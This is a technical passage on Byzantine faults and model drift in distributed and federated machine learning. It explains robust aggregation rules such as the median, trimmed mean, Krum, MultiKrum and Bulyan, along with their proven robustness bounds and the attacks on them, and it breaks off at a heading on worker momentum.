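# Byzantine faults and model drift in distributed machine learning

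## How models are trained and served on many machines, and what can go wrong

Distributed machine learning means training or running one model on many computers at once. Developers use it when a model and its data do not fit on a single machine, or when a single machine would take too long. *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* (Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues, 2017) mentions an image classifier for which Google reportedly used 16,000 processors as early as 2012.

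Spreading the work across many machines brings two kinds of problems. The first is that some machines may break, be misconfigured or belong to an attacker, and then send wrong numbers to the rest. Computer scientists call the most general fault of this kind a Byzantine fault. The second is model drift, a broad term for a model's gradual departure from the behaviour its developers want as the data, the local copies of the model or the serving software change.

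### One round of training

Gradient descent trains a model by reducing a loss function, which measures how badly the model does on the training data with its current parameters. The gradient points in the direction that increases the loss fastest, so the computer moves the parameters a small step in the opposite direction, then repeats. In practice, each step uses a noisy estimate of the gradient, computed from a small random sample of the data called a mini-batch. This variant is called stochastic gradient descent (SGD).

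In data-parallel training every machine holds a full copy of the model and its own share of the data. (The alternative, model parallelism, cuts up the model itself.) A machine that computes an update from its share is a worker, and the machine that combines the updates is the server. With n workers, one round runs as follows:

1. The server broadcasts the current parameters $x_t$ to all workers.
2. Each worker i draws a mini-batch from its own data, computes a gradient estimate $V_i$ at $x_t$, and sends it to the server.
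3. The server applies an aggregation rule F, a function that turns the n updates into one. Usually F is the plain average.
4. The server takes the step $x_{t+1} = x_t - \gamma F(V_1, \dots, V_n)$, where γ is the step size, and the next round begins.

Step 3 averages the workers' estimates to reduce noise. If all workers draw independently from the same data, the average of n estimates has 1/n the variance of a single estimate, so a thousand workers give a much steadier step than one.

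Blanchard and colleagues assume that the server waits for every machine and counts a missing update as zero. Other systems let the server move on as soon as any update arrives. *Rina* (2024), a paper on communication between training machines, reports that waiting tends to make the model more accurate but slows training.

### Where the sum takes place

A central server has to receive every update, and with many workers its network link becomes the bottleneck. All-reduce needs no central server. The machines sum the updates among themselves, and each ends the round with the same total. The common form arranges the machines in a ring. *Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training* (2025) describes the case of three GPUs, the graphics processors on which most models train. Each GPU splits its gradient into three chunks, a, b and c. It passes one chunk to its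 neighbour, which adds its own version of that chunk and passes the sum on. After two such steps, each GPU holds the complete sum of one chunk, for example $a_0 + a_1 + a_2$. In two more steps, the GPUs pass the complete sums round the ring until each has all three.

If each of n GPUs sends its whole update, of size M, to every other GPU, each transmits (n − 1)M. In the ring, each transmits about 2M(n − 1)/n, according to *The Life of a Token* (2026). For a thousand GPUs, that is a little under 2M per GPU instead of 999M.

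In the ring, GPUs pass on running totals after the first hop, so a faulty machine's wrong number is added to the sum before anyone can compare it with the others. A central server holds all n updates separately and can at least compare them.

Federated learning suits data that cannot leave the place where they were collected. The workers, called clients, may be phones, sensors or hospitals, and they send only model updates. Because their connections are slow, each client takes several training steps before sending an update. In each round of the standard algorithm, Federated Averaging, the server picks some of the clients and sends them the model x. Each client i copies x, takes K gradient steps on its own data to reach a local model $y_i$, and returns the difference $y_i - x$. The server averages these differences, in many versions scales the average by a separate server step size, and adds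 the result to x.

After training, a provider with many users serves the model from many replicas, which are copies on different machines, and software sends each request to one of them. The replicas normally don't combine their results, so a fault in the one that handles a request passes directly into the user's answer.

### Crash faults and Byzantine faults

*Byzantine Fault Tolerance in Distributed Machine Learning* (Bouhata, Moumen and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes several ways a machine can fail. In a crash fault, the machine stops and loses its internal state. In an omission fault, it fails to respond to some inputs, and in a timing fault, it responds too early or too late. A Byzantine fault is arbitrary behaviour, so it includes all of these as well as a machine that responds promptly and in the right format but with the wrong content.

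A crash is comparatively easy to tolerate if the other machines can detect it. Schneider (1990), in *Implementing Fault-Tolerant Services Using the State Machine Approach*, called such detectable failures "fail-stop" and thought it good enough for most applications to assume that failures are of this kind. He had only anecdotal evidence of Byzantine failures but advised designers of life-critical systems to allow for them. A Byzantine worker may send anything, whether the cause is malice, a software bug or a chip that miscalculates without raising an error signal (silent data corruption).

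The name comes from a story. Lamport, Shostak and Pease (1982), in *The Byzantine Generals Problem*, imagined generals camped around an enemy city who can communicate only by messenger, and some of whom are traitors. The loyal generals must all settle on the same plan, and a few traitors must not be able to talk them into a bad one. (The generals were Albanian in the first version, until a colleague pointed out to Lamport that there were Albanians outside Albania who might read it.)

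Three generals, a commander and two lieutenants, cannot solve the problem if one of them is a traitor. Suppose one lieutenant receives the order "attack" from the commander, but the other lieutenant reports having received "retreat". Either the other lieutenant is lying or the commander sent two different orders. The loyal lieutenant sees the same messages in both cases and so cannot tell which of them is the traitor. With four generals, each lieutenant can take the majority of three reports. Lamport and colleagues prove that, in general, tolerating f traitors requires at least 3f + 1 generals. Unforgeable signatures remove this bound because a traitor can no longer misreport what someone else said.

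The remedy for computers is replication with voting, in which several machines run the same program on the same input and the system accepts the majority's output. Schneider's paper describes the general form, state machine replication. If every copy of a deterministic program starts in the same state and processes the same requests in the same order, all non-faulty copies produce the same output. With 2f + 1 copies, f wrong outputs still leave a majority of f + 1 correct ones. If machines can fail only by stopping, and the others can detect this, f + 1 copies are enough because any output that appears is correct. The 2f + 1 figure covers only the vote on outputs. The copies must first agree on their input, which is the Byzantine generals problem and requires 3f + 1 copies if messages are unsigned.

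This remedy requires a lot of redundant computation when applied to training. To mask a single faulty worker, three machines must compute every gradient, so two thirds of the hardware adds nothing to the speed of training. Masking ten requires twenty-one copies of each calculation. Blanchard and colleagues describe two bad options. The workers can agree on a sample of data and all repeat the heavy computation on it, which defeats the purpose of dividing the work. Or they can agree only on which update to apply, but then they cannot check whether anyone computed it from real data.

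Faults are harder to detect when the training data are private. If scans may not leave a hospital, no outside machine can repeat the hospital's calculation. Majority voting is also unreliable here. Lamport and colleagues base it on the assumption that all healthy processors produce the same output, which requires the same input, but two hospitals with different patients send different gradients even when both calculate correctly.

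Replication is still practical for the server because its task is small and deterministic, and every copy can receive the same updates. Blanchard and colleagues therefore assume a reliable server and leave its protection to the classical techniques. The unsolved problem is what a reliable server should do with n different vectors when up to f of them may be nonsense.

### What one worker can do to an average

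The plain average offers no protection at all. Let workers 1 to n − 1 be honest, and let an attacker who controls worker n know their updates. The attacker wants the average to equal some vector U, and has worker n send

$$V_n = nU - \sum_{i=1}^{n-1} V_i .$$

The server then computes

$$\frac{1}{n}\left(\sum_{i=1}^{n-1} V_i + V_n\right) = \frac{1}{n}\, nU = U .$$

For example, if three honest workers send 0.8, 1.0 and 1.2 for a parameter and the attacker wants the average of all four workers to be −5, the fourth worker sends 4 × (−5) − 3 = −23. Blanchard and colleagues prove that the same attack works on any weighted sum with nonzero weights, so weighting the workers differently does not help unless the bad worker gets a weight of zero. To do that, the server would need to know which worker is bad.

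An attacker needs much less knowledge than this proof assumes. An attacker who has seen none of the other updates can send nU, which makes the average U plus 1/n times the sum of the honest updates. This misses the target U by roughly the size of an ordinary training step, which hardly matters if the aim is to wreck the model. A memory error can also wreck the model. If it turns one entry of one update into $10^{30}$, the average over a thousand workers has an entry of about $10^{27}$, and the next step moves that parameter outside any useful range.

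Discarding extremely large values would catch the memory error, but an attacker can stay below whatever limit the server sets. This is why researchers study robust aggregation, which replaces the average with a rule whose error stays bounded when up to f of the n updates are arbitrary.

### Four kinds of drift

Writers on machine learning use the word "drift" for at least four things, which enter at different points.

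Client drift arises during training in federated learning. If two phones train a shared keyboard model, and one owner types mostly recipes while the other types mostly legal letters, a hundred local steps will move each phone's copy towards its owner's kind of text. Karimireddy, Kale and colleagues (2019) explain in *SCAFFOLD* why averaging the copies does not simply undo this. Each local model moves towards the optimum of its own client's loss, so the server's model moves towards the average of those optima, which generally differs from the optimum of the average loss. This can happen without any fault or change in the data over time, and it persists even when every client takes part in every round and computes exact gradients.

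The next two kinds come from changes in the world after training. Data drift is a change over time in P(X), the distribution of a model's inputs X. For example, an app that learned to identify plants from summer photographs starts to receive winter ones. The plants' correct names are the same, but the model has seen few bare branches. Concept drift is a change in P(y|X), the distribution of the correct answer y for a given input X. For example, a model that estimates house prices receives the same description of a three-bedroom house ten years later, but the correct price has risen.

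Papers define "data drift" and "concept drift" differently. *Time to Retrain?* (2024), a paper on detecting concept drift, criticizes the interchangeable use of the two terms and counts a change as pure data drift only if P(y|X) stays the same. *Frouros* (2022), which describes a software library for drift detection, applies "data drift" to any change in P(X). The survey *Learning under Concept Drift* (2020) calls a change in either distribution concept drift. The distinction matters in practice because a monitor that checks only the inputs will miss a change in the right answers if the inputs look the same as before, as in the house-price example.

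Served-model change occurs when the serving system changes the outputs of a model offered under the same name. The cause may be new weights, software, settings or hardware. For example, a shop might use a rented language model to sort customers' letters into refunds and repairs. The provider updates its software one night, and the next morning the same letter gets the other label, even though the letters, the correct labels and the shop's own setup have not changed.

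### When an honest machine looks faulty

*Divergence-Based Adaptive Aggregation for Byzantine Robust Federated Learning* (2026) lists client drift and Byzantine attacks as two separate challenges of the same federated system. They do have different causes, but the server that combines the updates receives only vectors, with no information about what caused them. Suppose ten hospitals train a model together, and for one parameter nine of them send values close to 1 while the tenth sends −4. The tenth hospital may have bought a new scanner last week, so that its images now differ from everyone else's. Or its computer's memory may be failing, or somebody may have broken into its network. The server receives −4 in each case, so, like the lieutenant with two contradictory orders, it cannot tell which explanation is right.

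The server can be wrong whether it includes the −4 or leaves it out. Including it lowers the average from 1 to 0.5, which is the right step if the hospital is honest but a needless loss of progress if its machine is broken. Leaving it out protects the server if the value is a fault, but otherwise discards the only evidence about the new scanner. A long record of normal updates does not settle the question, because a fault or a change of scanner can begin after a year of them.

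Even moderate differences between workers' data can cause problems. Ruan, Wang and Liu (2026) point out in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed SGD* that differences in data make honest updates diverge, which makes it harder for an aggregation rule to separate them from malicious ones. Random noise from mini-batches adds to the spread. A wide spread also gives an attacker a larger range of harmful updates that look ordinary.

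Even the definitions overlap. Blanchard and colleagues list biased distribution of the data among the practical causes of Byzantine failure, and *Byzantine Machine Learning* (2023), a primer on the field, counts machines with corrupt data as Byzantine along with machines that misbehave. *Privacy Preserving Machine Learning Workflow* (2026) uses a single check for anomalous updates, meant to catch attackers, clients with labelling errors and clients whose data have shifted. (It calls all of this "client drift", a different sense from the one above.) The check is sensible, but it doesn't settle how to respond when it finds an anomaly. The response affects more than the current round, because Ruan and colleagues define the goal of training as minimising the average loss over the honest workers only. If the server's operator classes the tenth hospital as Byzantine, then under that goal the model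 no longer has to be accurate for its patients.

The server would have more information if it tested each update on its own clean dataset, but Ruan and colleagues note that such a dataset is often unavailable in practice.

Users of a served model face a similar problem with outputs instead of updates. The shop whose letter changed category overnight cannot tell from the label alone whether the provider installed a new version or one replica developed a fault. The change may also be due to chance, since many language models choose their words partly at random and can answer the same letter differently each time.

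## Proofs about rules for combining updates

A proof about an aggregation rule covers every message that a Byzantine worker could send, including attacks that nobody has thought of yet, whereas an experiment tests only the attacks its designers chose. However, the proof's guarantee applies only to systems that meet all of its assumptions.

Suppose seven workers send the server a value for a single parameter. Five are honest and send 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2, which average 1.0. The other two are Byzantine and both send −10. The plain average of all seven is −2.14, so the next step moves the parameter in the wrong direction.

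### Rules that treat each parameter separately

An update is a list of d numbers, one for each parameter of the model. Each position in the list is a coordinate. The coordinate-wise median takes the middle value in each coordinate. In the example, the server sorts the values as −10, −10, 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1, 1.2 and outputs the fourth, 0.9. It would output the same number if the two Byzantine workers had each sent −10,000,000.

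The trimmed mean discards the f largest and f smallest values in each coordinate and averages the remaining n − 2f. With f = 2, the server discards both −10s along with 1.1 and 1.2. The average of 0.8, 0.9 and 1.0 is again 0.9. *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2018) analysed both rules for distributed training.

*Heterogeneity-calibrated Byzantine-robust distributed composite quantile regression* (2026) contains a short argument for why trimming works. The server discards the f largest and f smallest values. Since there are at most f Byzantine workers, at most f values can be larger than every honest value, so all of these are among the f largest and the server discards them. The same holds for values smaller than every honest value. Any Byzantine value that remains therefore lies between the smallest and largest honest values.

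When a model has more than one parameter, these rules usually produce an update that no worker sent. In an example from the tutorial slides *Introduction to Robust Machine-Learning* (Pinot and Gupta, 2023), five workers send (3, 6), (1, 2), (3, 4), (6, 3) and (8, 1). The coordinate-wise median is (3, 3), and the trimmed mean with f = 1 is (4, 3).

Sorting n values in each of d coordinates takes time of order dn log n. *Efficient Byzantine-Resilient Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2021) describes this as too slow when d is very large. That seems too harsh, since even a plain average must read all dn numbers, and the extra factor of log n is only about ten for a thousand workers. A selection algorithm, which finds the middle value without sorting the others, can remove most of that factor.

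A more serious weakness of the median is that it does not depend on how far away the other values are. *Fixing by Mixing* (Allouah, Gupta and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which 50 honest workers send −1, another 50 honest workers send +1, and a single Byzantine worker also sends +1. The honest average is 0, but the median is +1 because the Byzantine worker puts +1 in the majority. The trimmed mean with f = 1 drops the highest and lowest values and outputs 1/99, or about 0.01.

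A different weakness of the trimmed mean is that the server must choose how many values to drop. If it drops only one at each end in the seven-worker example, one of the −10s remains and the result is −1.24. If it drops three at each end, only the median is left.

### Rules that compare whole updates

The geometric median is the point with the smallest total distance to the n updates. The plain average instead minimizes the total of squared distances, so a remote update has a large influence on it. With unsquared distances, a small step straight towards an update reduces that update's contribution to the total by the same amount however far away the update is. In one dimension the geometric median is the ordinary median, so the seven workers' updates again give 0.9.

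The geometric median generally has no formula in higher dimensions, so the server has to approximate it in repeated passes, each of which computes n distances and takes on the order of dn operations. Like the ordinary median, it can also jump toward one group when honest updates form two groups of nearly equal size.

Krum outputs one of the updates unchanged. Blanchard and colleagues introduce it after rejecting two simpler ideas. The first chooses the update with the smallest sum of squared distances to all the others, which is always the update nearest the plain average. Two attackers can exploit this together. In the seven-worker example, if one attacker sends −65 and the other sends −10, the average is exactly −10, so the server chooses the second attacker's value. The second idea examines every group of n − f updates and keeps the tightest one. This resists the attack, but with 100 workers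 and f = 20 the server would have to check about 5 × 10²⁰ groups.

Krum combines the two ideas by scoring each update against only its nearest neighbours. An update's score is the sum of its squared distances to the n − f − 2 updates closest to it, and the server outputs the update with the lowest score. Distant updates no longer affect the scores of honest updates. On Pinot and Gupta's five vectors, Krum selects (3, 4).

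Later papers, including that of Allouah and colleagues, count one more neighbour. In the original example, a worker that sent 1.0 now scores 0.01 + 0.01 + 0.04 + 0.04 = 0.10. The values 0.9 and 1.1 score 0.15 each, and the −10s score in the hundreds. The output is therefore 1.0, which happens to equal the honest average. In the original version, 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1 tie at 0.06, and the server picks the one from the lowest-numbered worker. The later version also works for any f below n/2, whereas the original needs 2f + 2 < n.

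Blanchard and colleagues report that Krum's running time is of order n²(d + log n), because the server has to compare every pair of updates. With a thousand workers, this is about a hundred times as long as sorting the values in each coordinate would take. Krum also outputs a single worker's estimate without averaging it with others, so all of that worker's noise remains.

MultiKrum recovers some of that benefit. The server computes the same scores but averages the m lowest-scoring updates. *Byzantine Accountability Without Consensus* (2026) points out that m = 1 gives Krum and m = n gives the plain average. With m = n − f = 5, the server in the seven-worker example keeps the five honest values and outputs 1.0.

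### When small lies do more damage

Now let the two attackers send 0.8, a value that one of the honest workers also sent.

| Rule | Two workers send −10 | Two workers send 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | −2.14 | 0.943 |
| Median and geometric median | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Trimmed mean (f = 2) | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Krum (later version) | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| MultiKrum (m = 5) | 1.0 | 0.86 |

The honest average is still 1.0, and the plain average now comes closest to it because its error is proportional to the distance between the false values and the honest average, which is small here. The median and the trimmed mean are off by 0.1 in both cases. MultiKrum does worse than these three because three workers now send 0.8, and being close together improves their scores. The server averages those three values with 0.9 and 1.0 and leaves out 1.1 and 1.2, which are both honest. The original Krum outputs 0.8,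 the value the attackers sent.

Robust rules limit the damage when false updates are far from the honest ones, but they can do worse than the plain average when the false updates are close. The server can't switch to the better rule for each case because it doesn't know whether any worker is lying. Attackers can exploit this weakness by keeping their values within the spread of the honest ones.

### Errors hidden in a single coordinate

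Krum has a weakness in high dimension because it measures distance over the whole update. Suppose that an update has a million coordinates and that honest values typically lie 0.01 from their average in each coordinate. These small differences add up to a distance of about 0.01 × √1,000,000 = 10 between an honest update and the honest average, and about 14 between two honest updates.

An attacker who knows the honest updates can send their exact average with 9 added to one coordinate. This update is about √(10² + 9²) ≈ 13.5 from each honest update, closer than the honest updates are to one another. It therefore gets the lowest score, and Krum selects it, with an error 900 times the usual spread in that coordinate. *Cronus* (2019), a paper on collaborative learning, describes this attack and credits it to El Mhamdi and colleagues, who proposed a remedy called Bulyan in 2018.

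Bulyan filters the updates by distance first and then filters the numbers within them. *Combining Differential Privacy and Byzantine Resilience in Distributed SGD* (2021) describes the version built on Krum:

1. The server uses Krum repeatedly until it has selected n − 2f − 2 updates.
2. In each coordinate, it finds the median of the selected values.
3. It averages the n − 4f − 2 values closest to that median.

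The count in step 1 ensures that 2f + 3 candidates are left when the server looks for the last update, the fewest on which the original Krum is guaranteed to work. Other papers use slightly different counts. *FedGraM* (2025), for example, selects n − 2f updates and averages n − 4f values in each coordinate.

With eleven workers (n) and two attackers (f), Bulyan selects five updates, which may include both attackers' updates. In the coordinate under attack, the five values might be −0.01, 0, 0.01, 9 and 9. The median is 0.01. Since n − 4f − 2 = 1, the server outputs only that value, and the attack has almost no effect.

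Bulyan needs n ≥ 4f + 3, so it cannot run on seven workers with f = 2. With twenty workers it tolerates four Byzantine ones, whereas the median tolerates nine. The coordinate-wise median and the trimmed mean also stop the single-coordinate attack by themselves, since each handles every coordinate separately. Bulyan adds a check on the update as a whole, which requires roughly twice as many workers.

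The same gap can let through errors from faulty hardware, with no attacker involved. Xie, Koyejo and Gupta (2018), in *Generalized Byzantine-tolerant SGD*, consider faults that strike different workers in different coordinates. Suppose each of seven workers sends an update with one corrupt number, all in different coordinates. Krum outputs one whole update, so its output must include a corrupt number. The coordinate-wise median handles each coordinate separately, so at most one of the seven values it compares is corrupt. Xie and colleagues limit the number of bad values per coordinate instead of the number of bad workers, and prove that both the plain average and Krum fail under this definition.

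### The robustness coefficient

Comparing rules on examples shows how they fail, but a guarantee has to cover all inputs. Allouah and colleagues defined one that many later papers use. Let S be any group of n − f workers, and let $\bar{x}_S$ be the average of their updates. A rule F is robust with coefficient κ if, for every possible set of updates and every such group,

$$\|F(x_1,\dots,x_n) - \bar{x}_S\|^2 \le \kappa \cdot \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{i \in S}\|x_i - \bar{x}_S\|^2 .$$

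The left side is the squared error of the rule if S is the honest group. The sum on the right, divided by the size of S, is the variance of the honest updates. The inequality has to hold for every group because the server does not know which workers are honest.

In the seven-worker example, the honest variance is 0.02. The median's error is 0.1, so its squared error is 0.01 and the ratio of squared error to variance is 0.5. For the plain average, the ratio is about 0.16 when the attackers send 0.8 and about 494 when they send −10. It grows without limit as the attackers send more extreme values, so the plain average has no finite κ. Because κ describes the worst case over all inputs, a single example can only give a lower bound on it.

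No rule can bring κ below f/(n − 2f). Allouah and colleagues prove this with two situations in which the server receives the same numbers. In both, n − f workers send 0 and f send 1.

Suppose first that all the workers who sent 0 are honest. Their updates have zero variance, so the inequality allows no error and the rule must output exactly 0.

Now suppose instead that the f workers who sent 1 are honest, and that f of those who sent 0 are Byzantine. The honest group consists of f ones and n − 2f zeros. Its average is f/(n − f), and its variance is f(n − 2f)/(n − f)². The server has received the same numbers as before, so it still outputs 0. The squared error is f²/(n − f)², and dividing by the variance gives

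$$\kappa \ge \frac{f}{n-2f}.$$

For seven workers with f = 2, the bound is 2/3. It depends only on the share of Byzantine workers, so adding workers without changing that share does not lower the bound. The bound is 0.125 when 10% of workers are Byzantine, 2 at 40%, and 24.5 at 49%.

By the same argument, f must stay below n/2. If three of six workers send 0 and the other three send 1, either group could be the honest one. The rule would have to output both exactly 0 and exactly 1, which is impossible.

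The proof also implies that any rule with a finite κ for f = 1 must sometimes completely ignore an honest worker with unusual data. Suppose nine of the ten hospitals send exactly 1 and the tenth sends −4. The rule must output exactly 1, even if all ten hospitals are honest, because the nine that agree might be the only honest ones.

The variance of the honest updates is a demanding yardstick, because κ allows for the worst possible set of honest values. Yin and colleagues consider an easier case in which every honest worker holds a random sample of N examples from the same population. They aim for an error of order

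$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{N}}\left(\frac{f}{n} + \frac{1}{\sqrt{n}}\right).$$

With 100 workers, 10 of them Byzantine, both terms in the bracket equal 0.1. Adding workers shrinks the second term, but the first stays at 0.1 as long as a tenth of the workers are Byzantine. More data per worker reduces both.

### How good the known rules are

The proof for the geometric median is short. Let D be its distance from the honest average, and let $r_i$ be the distance of honest update i from that average. By the triangle inequality, the geometric median lies at least D − $r_i$ from update i. Moving from the honest average to the geometric median therefore lengthens the distance to update i by at least D − 2$r_i$. The move shortens the distance to each Byzantine update by at most D. The geometric median has the smallest total distance by definition, so the gains must cover the losses, which means that

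$$(n-2f)\,D \le 2\sum_{i \in S} r_i .$$

Squaring this gives κ ≤ 4((n − f)/(n − 2f))². The same proof covers the ordinary median in one dimension. Squared errors and variances both add across coordinates, so the bound also holds for the coordinate-wise median and does not grow with d.

This last step depends on the definition. *Byzantine-Robust Optimization under (L₀, L₁)-Smoothness* (2026) uses a definition with unsquared distances and obtains a bound for the coordinate-wise median that is √d times larger than in one dimension. For a model with a billion parameters, √d is about 32,000. The geometric median avoids this factor because it works on whole vectors. Neither result is wrong, because whether a bound is independent of dimension depends on both the rule and the definition.

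For the trimmed mean, Allouah and colleagues match every Byzantine value that survives trimming with a discarded honest value at least as far from the honest average. This gives the bound κ ≤ 6f(n − f)/(n − 2f)². Both the bound and the universal minimum shrink towards zero as the share of Byzantine workers does. For the two medians and Krum, they prove that κ stays at or above 1/3 however small f is. In the 101-worker example, the median misses the honest average by 1 and the honest variance is 1, so κ is at least 1 with a single Byzantine worker. The mixing step in their paper's title is a way to repair this weakness.

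Their analysis left out MultiKrum, although practitioners tend to prefer it to Krum. Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues (2026) prove a bound for it in *Byzantine Machine Learning: MultiKrum and an Optimal Notion of Robustness*. They also tighten the definition of the coefficient. A rule that satisfies the inequality above with κ = 5 also satisfies it with κ = 6, so they define κ* as the smallest value that works. The values of κ proved earlier are therefore upper bounds on κ*, including those that Allouah and colleagues had called exact.

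The first of the two main steps in the proof for MultiKrum shows that the selected updates have low scores. An update's score here is its average squared distance to its n − f nearest updates, counting itself. For an honest update, this is at most its average squared distance to the honest updates, which averages to twice the honest variance over all honest workers. The server selects the m updates with the lowest scores, so the average of those scores is also at most twice the honest variance.

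The second step shows that an update with a low score must lie near the honest average. Its n − f nearest updates and the n − f honest updates come from the same n workers, so the two groups share at least n − 2f members. The update is close to these shared members, and most of them cannot be far from the honest average. Combining the steps gives, for every m up to n − f,

$$\kappa^* \le (\sqrt{2}+1)^2\,\frac{n-f}{n-2f}.$$

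For Krum, this replaces a factor of 6 with one of about 5.83, an improvement of 3%. The gain for MultiKrum is larger. At most f of the m selected updates can be Byzantine, so their weight in the average falls as m grows. When m is greater than f, this yields a second bound,

$$\kappa^* \le \frac{n-f}{n-2f}\left(\frac{\sqrt{n-2f}+\sqrt{2f}}{\sqrt{m}}+\frac{f}{m}\right)^2 .$$

Whichever bound is smaller applies. With n = 20 and f = 4, the second becomes the smaller one from m = 10 upwards. (In the paper's main theorem, equation (1) has "≥" where the authors mean "≤". The proofs further on establish the upper bound.)

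The table gives the proven limits on κ* for n = 20 and f = 4. The figures for the medians and the trimmed mean follow from the formulas of Allouah and colleagues, and those for Krum and MultiKrum from Bareilles and colleagues.

| Rule | κ* is at least | κ* is at most |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinate-wise median | 1.00 | 7.11 |
| Geometric median | 1.00 | 7.11 |
| Trimmed mean | 0.33 | 2.67 |
| Krum | 1.29 | 7.77 |
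| MultiKrum (m = 16) | 1.33 | 4.43 |
| Any rule | 0.33 | |

In the construction that gives the lower limit for MultiKrum, four workers send −1, twelve send 0, and four send a number just below +1. The last four have slightly better scores than the first four, so the server averages them with the zeros and outputs about 0.25. If the workers near +1 are Byzantine and the others are honest, the honest average is −0.25. The squared error is about 0.25 and the honest variance is 0.1875, so their ratio is about 1.33, or four times the universal minimum.

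For the values of n and f in the table, the proofs don't establish that the trimmed mean is best or that MultiKrum is better than Krum, because every rule's range overlaps with every other rule's. MultiKrum's lower limit is slightly above Krum's. Bareilles and colleagues have shown a better guarantee for MultiKrum's worst case than for Krum's, but not that the worst case itself is better. Part of the order is known when there are few Byzantine workers. For 101 workers and f = 1, κ* is at most about 0.06 for the trimmed mean and at least 1 for the medians and Krum.

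The bound for MultiKrum could also be tightened. With f = 0 and m = n, MultiKrum is the plain average and has no error, but the bound is still 1. Bareilles and colleagues leave open the exact κ* of the trimmed mean and both medians.

Bareilles and colleagues' claim to have the first robustness proof for MultiKrum needs qualifying, because Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues (2022) had already proved a slightly adapted version robust under a different definition in *Byzantine Machine Learning Made Easy by Resilient Averaging of Momentums*. Pinot and Gupta's slides had also listed MultiKrum among the rules that satisfy the κ definition, but without a proof. The new result is a proved bound on κ. Bareilles and colleagues also describe their scoring as equivalent to the original, but Blanchard and colleagues' original counts one neighbour fewer. In the example with seven workers, this changes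 the output from 0.9 to 0.8.

A small κ doesn't rule out the single-coordinate attack on Krum. In that attack, the squared error was 9² = 81 and the honest variance was about 100, so the ratio was only 0.81. The guarantee limits the total error, but all of that error can still fall on one parameter.

### What the proofs take for granted

The proofs assume powerful attackers. *Accelerating Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning with Compressed Communication via Double Momentum* (Li, Liu and Yi, 2026) makes the usual assumption that Byzantine workers can read everyone's updates, know the aggregation rule and coordinate their actions. Faulty workers rarely have this much information in practice. The assumptions about the rest of the system are harder to meet.

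All of these guarantees require a limit on f that holds in every round. This limit is easy to get wrong in federated learning, because the server picks only some of the clients each round. *Temporal Exposure to Byzantine Vulnerability Under Intermittent Participation in Federated Learning* (2026) stresses that the share of Byzantine clients among those taking part is what matters. Suppose 20 of 100 clients are Byzantine and the server draws ten at random. On average two are Byzantine, but in about one round in nine there are four or more, which breaks the original Krum's condition that n ≥ 2f + 3. In about one round in forty, half or more are Byzantine, and no rule has a guarantee. A single such round may not ruin the model, since the damage depends on what the attackers send and how the honest updates are spread.

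The server also has to choose f in advance, and the updates don't reveal the right number. A cautious operator can set f high, but then a trimmed mean discards more of the honest workers' updates, and Bulyan may not run.

The server must be trustworthy and must see all n updates separately. The second requirement rules out the ring described earlier, in which machines pass on running totals. *Byzantine Accountability Without Consensus* explains why it is hard to replace the server with a group of equals. An average can be built up from partial sums, but a Krum score depends on all the updates at once. Krum is also discontinuous, so a tiny difference between two machines' numbers can lead them to select entirely different updates. A Byzantine worker may also send different updates to different machines.

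Finally, the honest updates must be comparable. Blanchard and colleagues assume that every honest worker draws independently from the same data, and their proof for Krum also requires the true gradient to be large relative to the noise. For n = 20 and f = 4, the gradient must be more than 9.5 times the standard deviation of a single worker's estimate. Gradients shrink as a model approaches an optimum, so the guarantee no longer holds late in training unless the workers use ever larger mini-batches.

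The κ definition removes that condition and does not require identical data, but the error it allows grows with the variance among honest workers, which appears on the right-hand side. Allouah and colleagues show that κ multiplied by a measure of the differences between honest workers also limits how far robust training can progress. Li and colleagues assume a bound on how much honest workers' gradients differ, because without one a server cannot tell honest workers from Byzantine ones.

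## Proofs about the limits set by noise and differing data

A finite robustness coefficient κ limits the error of a single round, but training takes thousands of rounds, and small errors in the same direction add up. The limit on each error depends on the spread of the honest updates. Part of that spread is mini-batch noise, which workers can average out over time. The rest comes from heterogeneity, the differences between the workers' data. Workers can't average this part out, and it would remain even if every worker used all of its data in every round.

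### Small lies that add up

Suppose many workers hold the same data and train a model with a single parameter x, whose loss is x²/2. The true gradient is x, so training should end at x = 0. Each honest worker sends x plus normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 1. A fifth of the workers are Byzantine and send x − 1. These values don't stand out, since about one honest value in six is lower.

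If the server takes the median, the false values pull it about 0.32 below the true gradient in every round. The server then moves x as if the gradient were x − 0.32, and training settles around x = 0.32. More rounds or a smaller step size would not help. The error that remains however long training runs is called the error floor.

*Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization* (Karimireddy, He and Jaggi, 2020) proved that every method that ignores history has such a floor. The paper calls these methods permutation-invariant because their result stays the same when the gradients are shuffled among the workers within each round. The median, the trimmed mean, the geometric median, Krum and Bulyan are all permutation-invariant when workers send plain gradients, so replacing one with another would not remove the floor.

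Two simplified cases show why memory matters. In the first, 900 honest workers all compute a gradient of 0, and 100 Byzantine workers always send 1. In the second, all 1,000 workers are honest but their gradients are noisy, so each worker has a 10% chance of computing 1 in any round and otherwise computes 0. The server receives about 900 zeros and 100 ones in both cases. The correct output is 0 in the first case and 0.1 in the second, so a server that uses only the current values must be wrong in at least one. A server that records who sent each value can tell the cases apart after a few rounds, because in the first case the same 100 workers send 1 every time.

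The squared gap between the two correct outputs is 0.01, which is roughly the Byzantine share, f/n = 0.1, times the noise variance of 0.09. The theorem has the same form. With noise variance σ², the final loss exceeds the minimum by at least the order of

$$\frac{f}{n}\cdot\frac{\sigma^2}{\mu},$$

where μ measures how sharply the loss curves around its minimum. The flatter the loss, the further the attackers can push the model.

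This worst-case result establishes this floor for some training problem, not for all. It also requires f to be at least 4(1 + log t) for t rounds. For a thousand rounds that means at least 32 Byzantine workers, so the theorem does not cover a small cluster with two or three bad machines, although the attack may still work there.

Noise can cause errors even without Byzantine workers. Karimireddy and colleagues give the example of a skewed distribution in which most gradients are close to 1 and a few are very large. Its mean is 1.5, but its median is 1.26, however many workers take part. They also trained models on images of handwritten digits, half of which showed one digit and a quarter another. With one image per mini-batch and no attackers, the models trained with median-based rules reached only 75% accuracy. These models had learned the two most common digits, while the rules treated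 gradients from the other eight as outliers.

### Worker momentum

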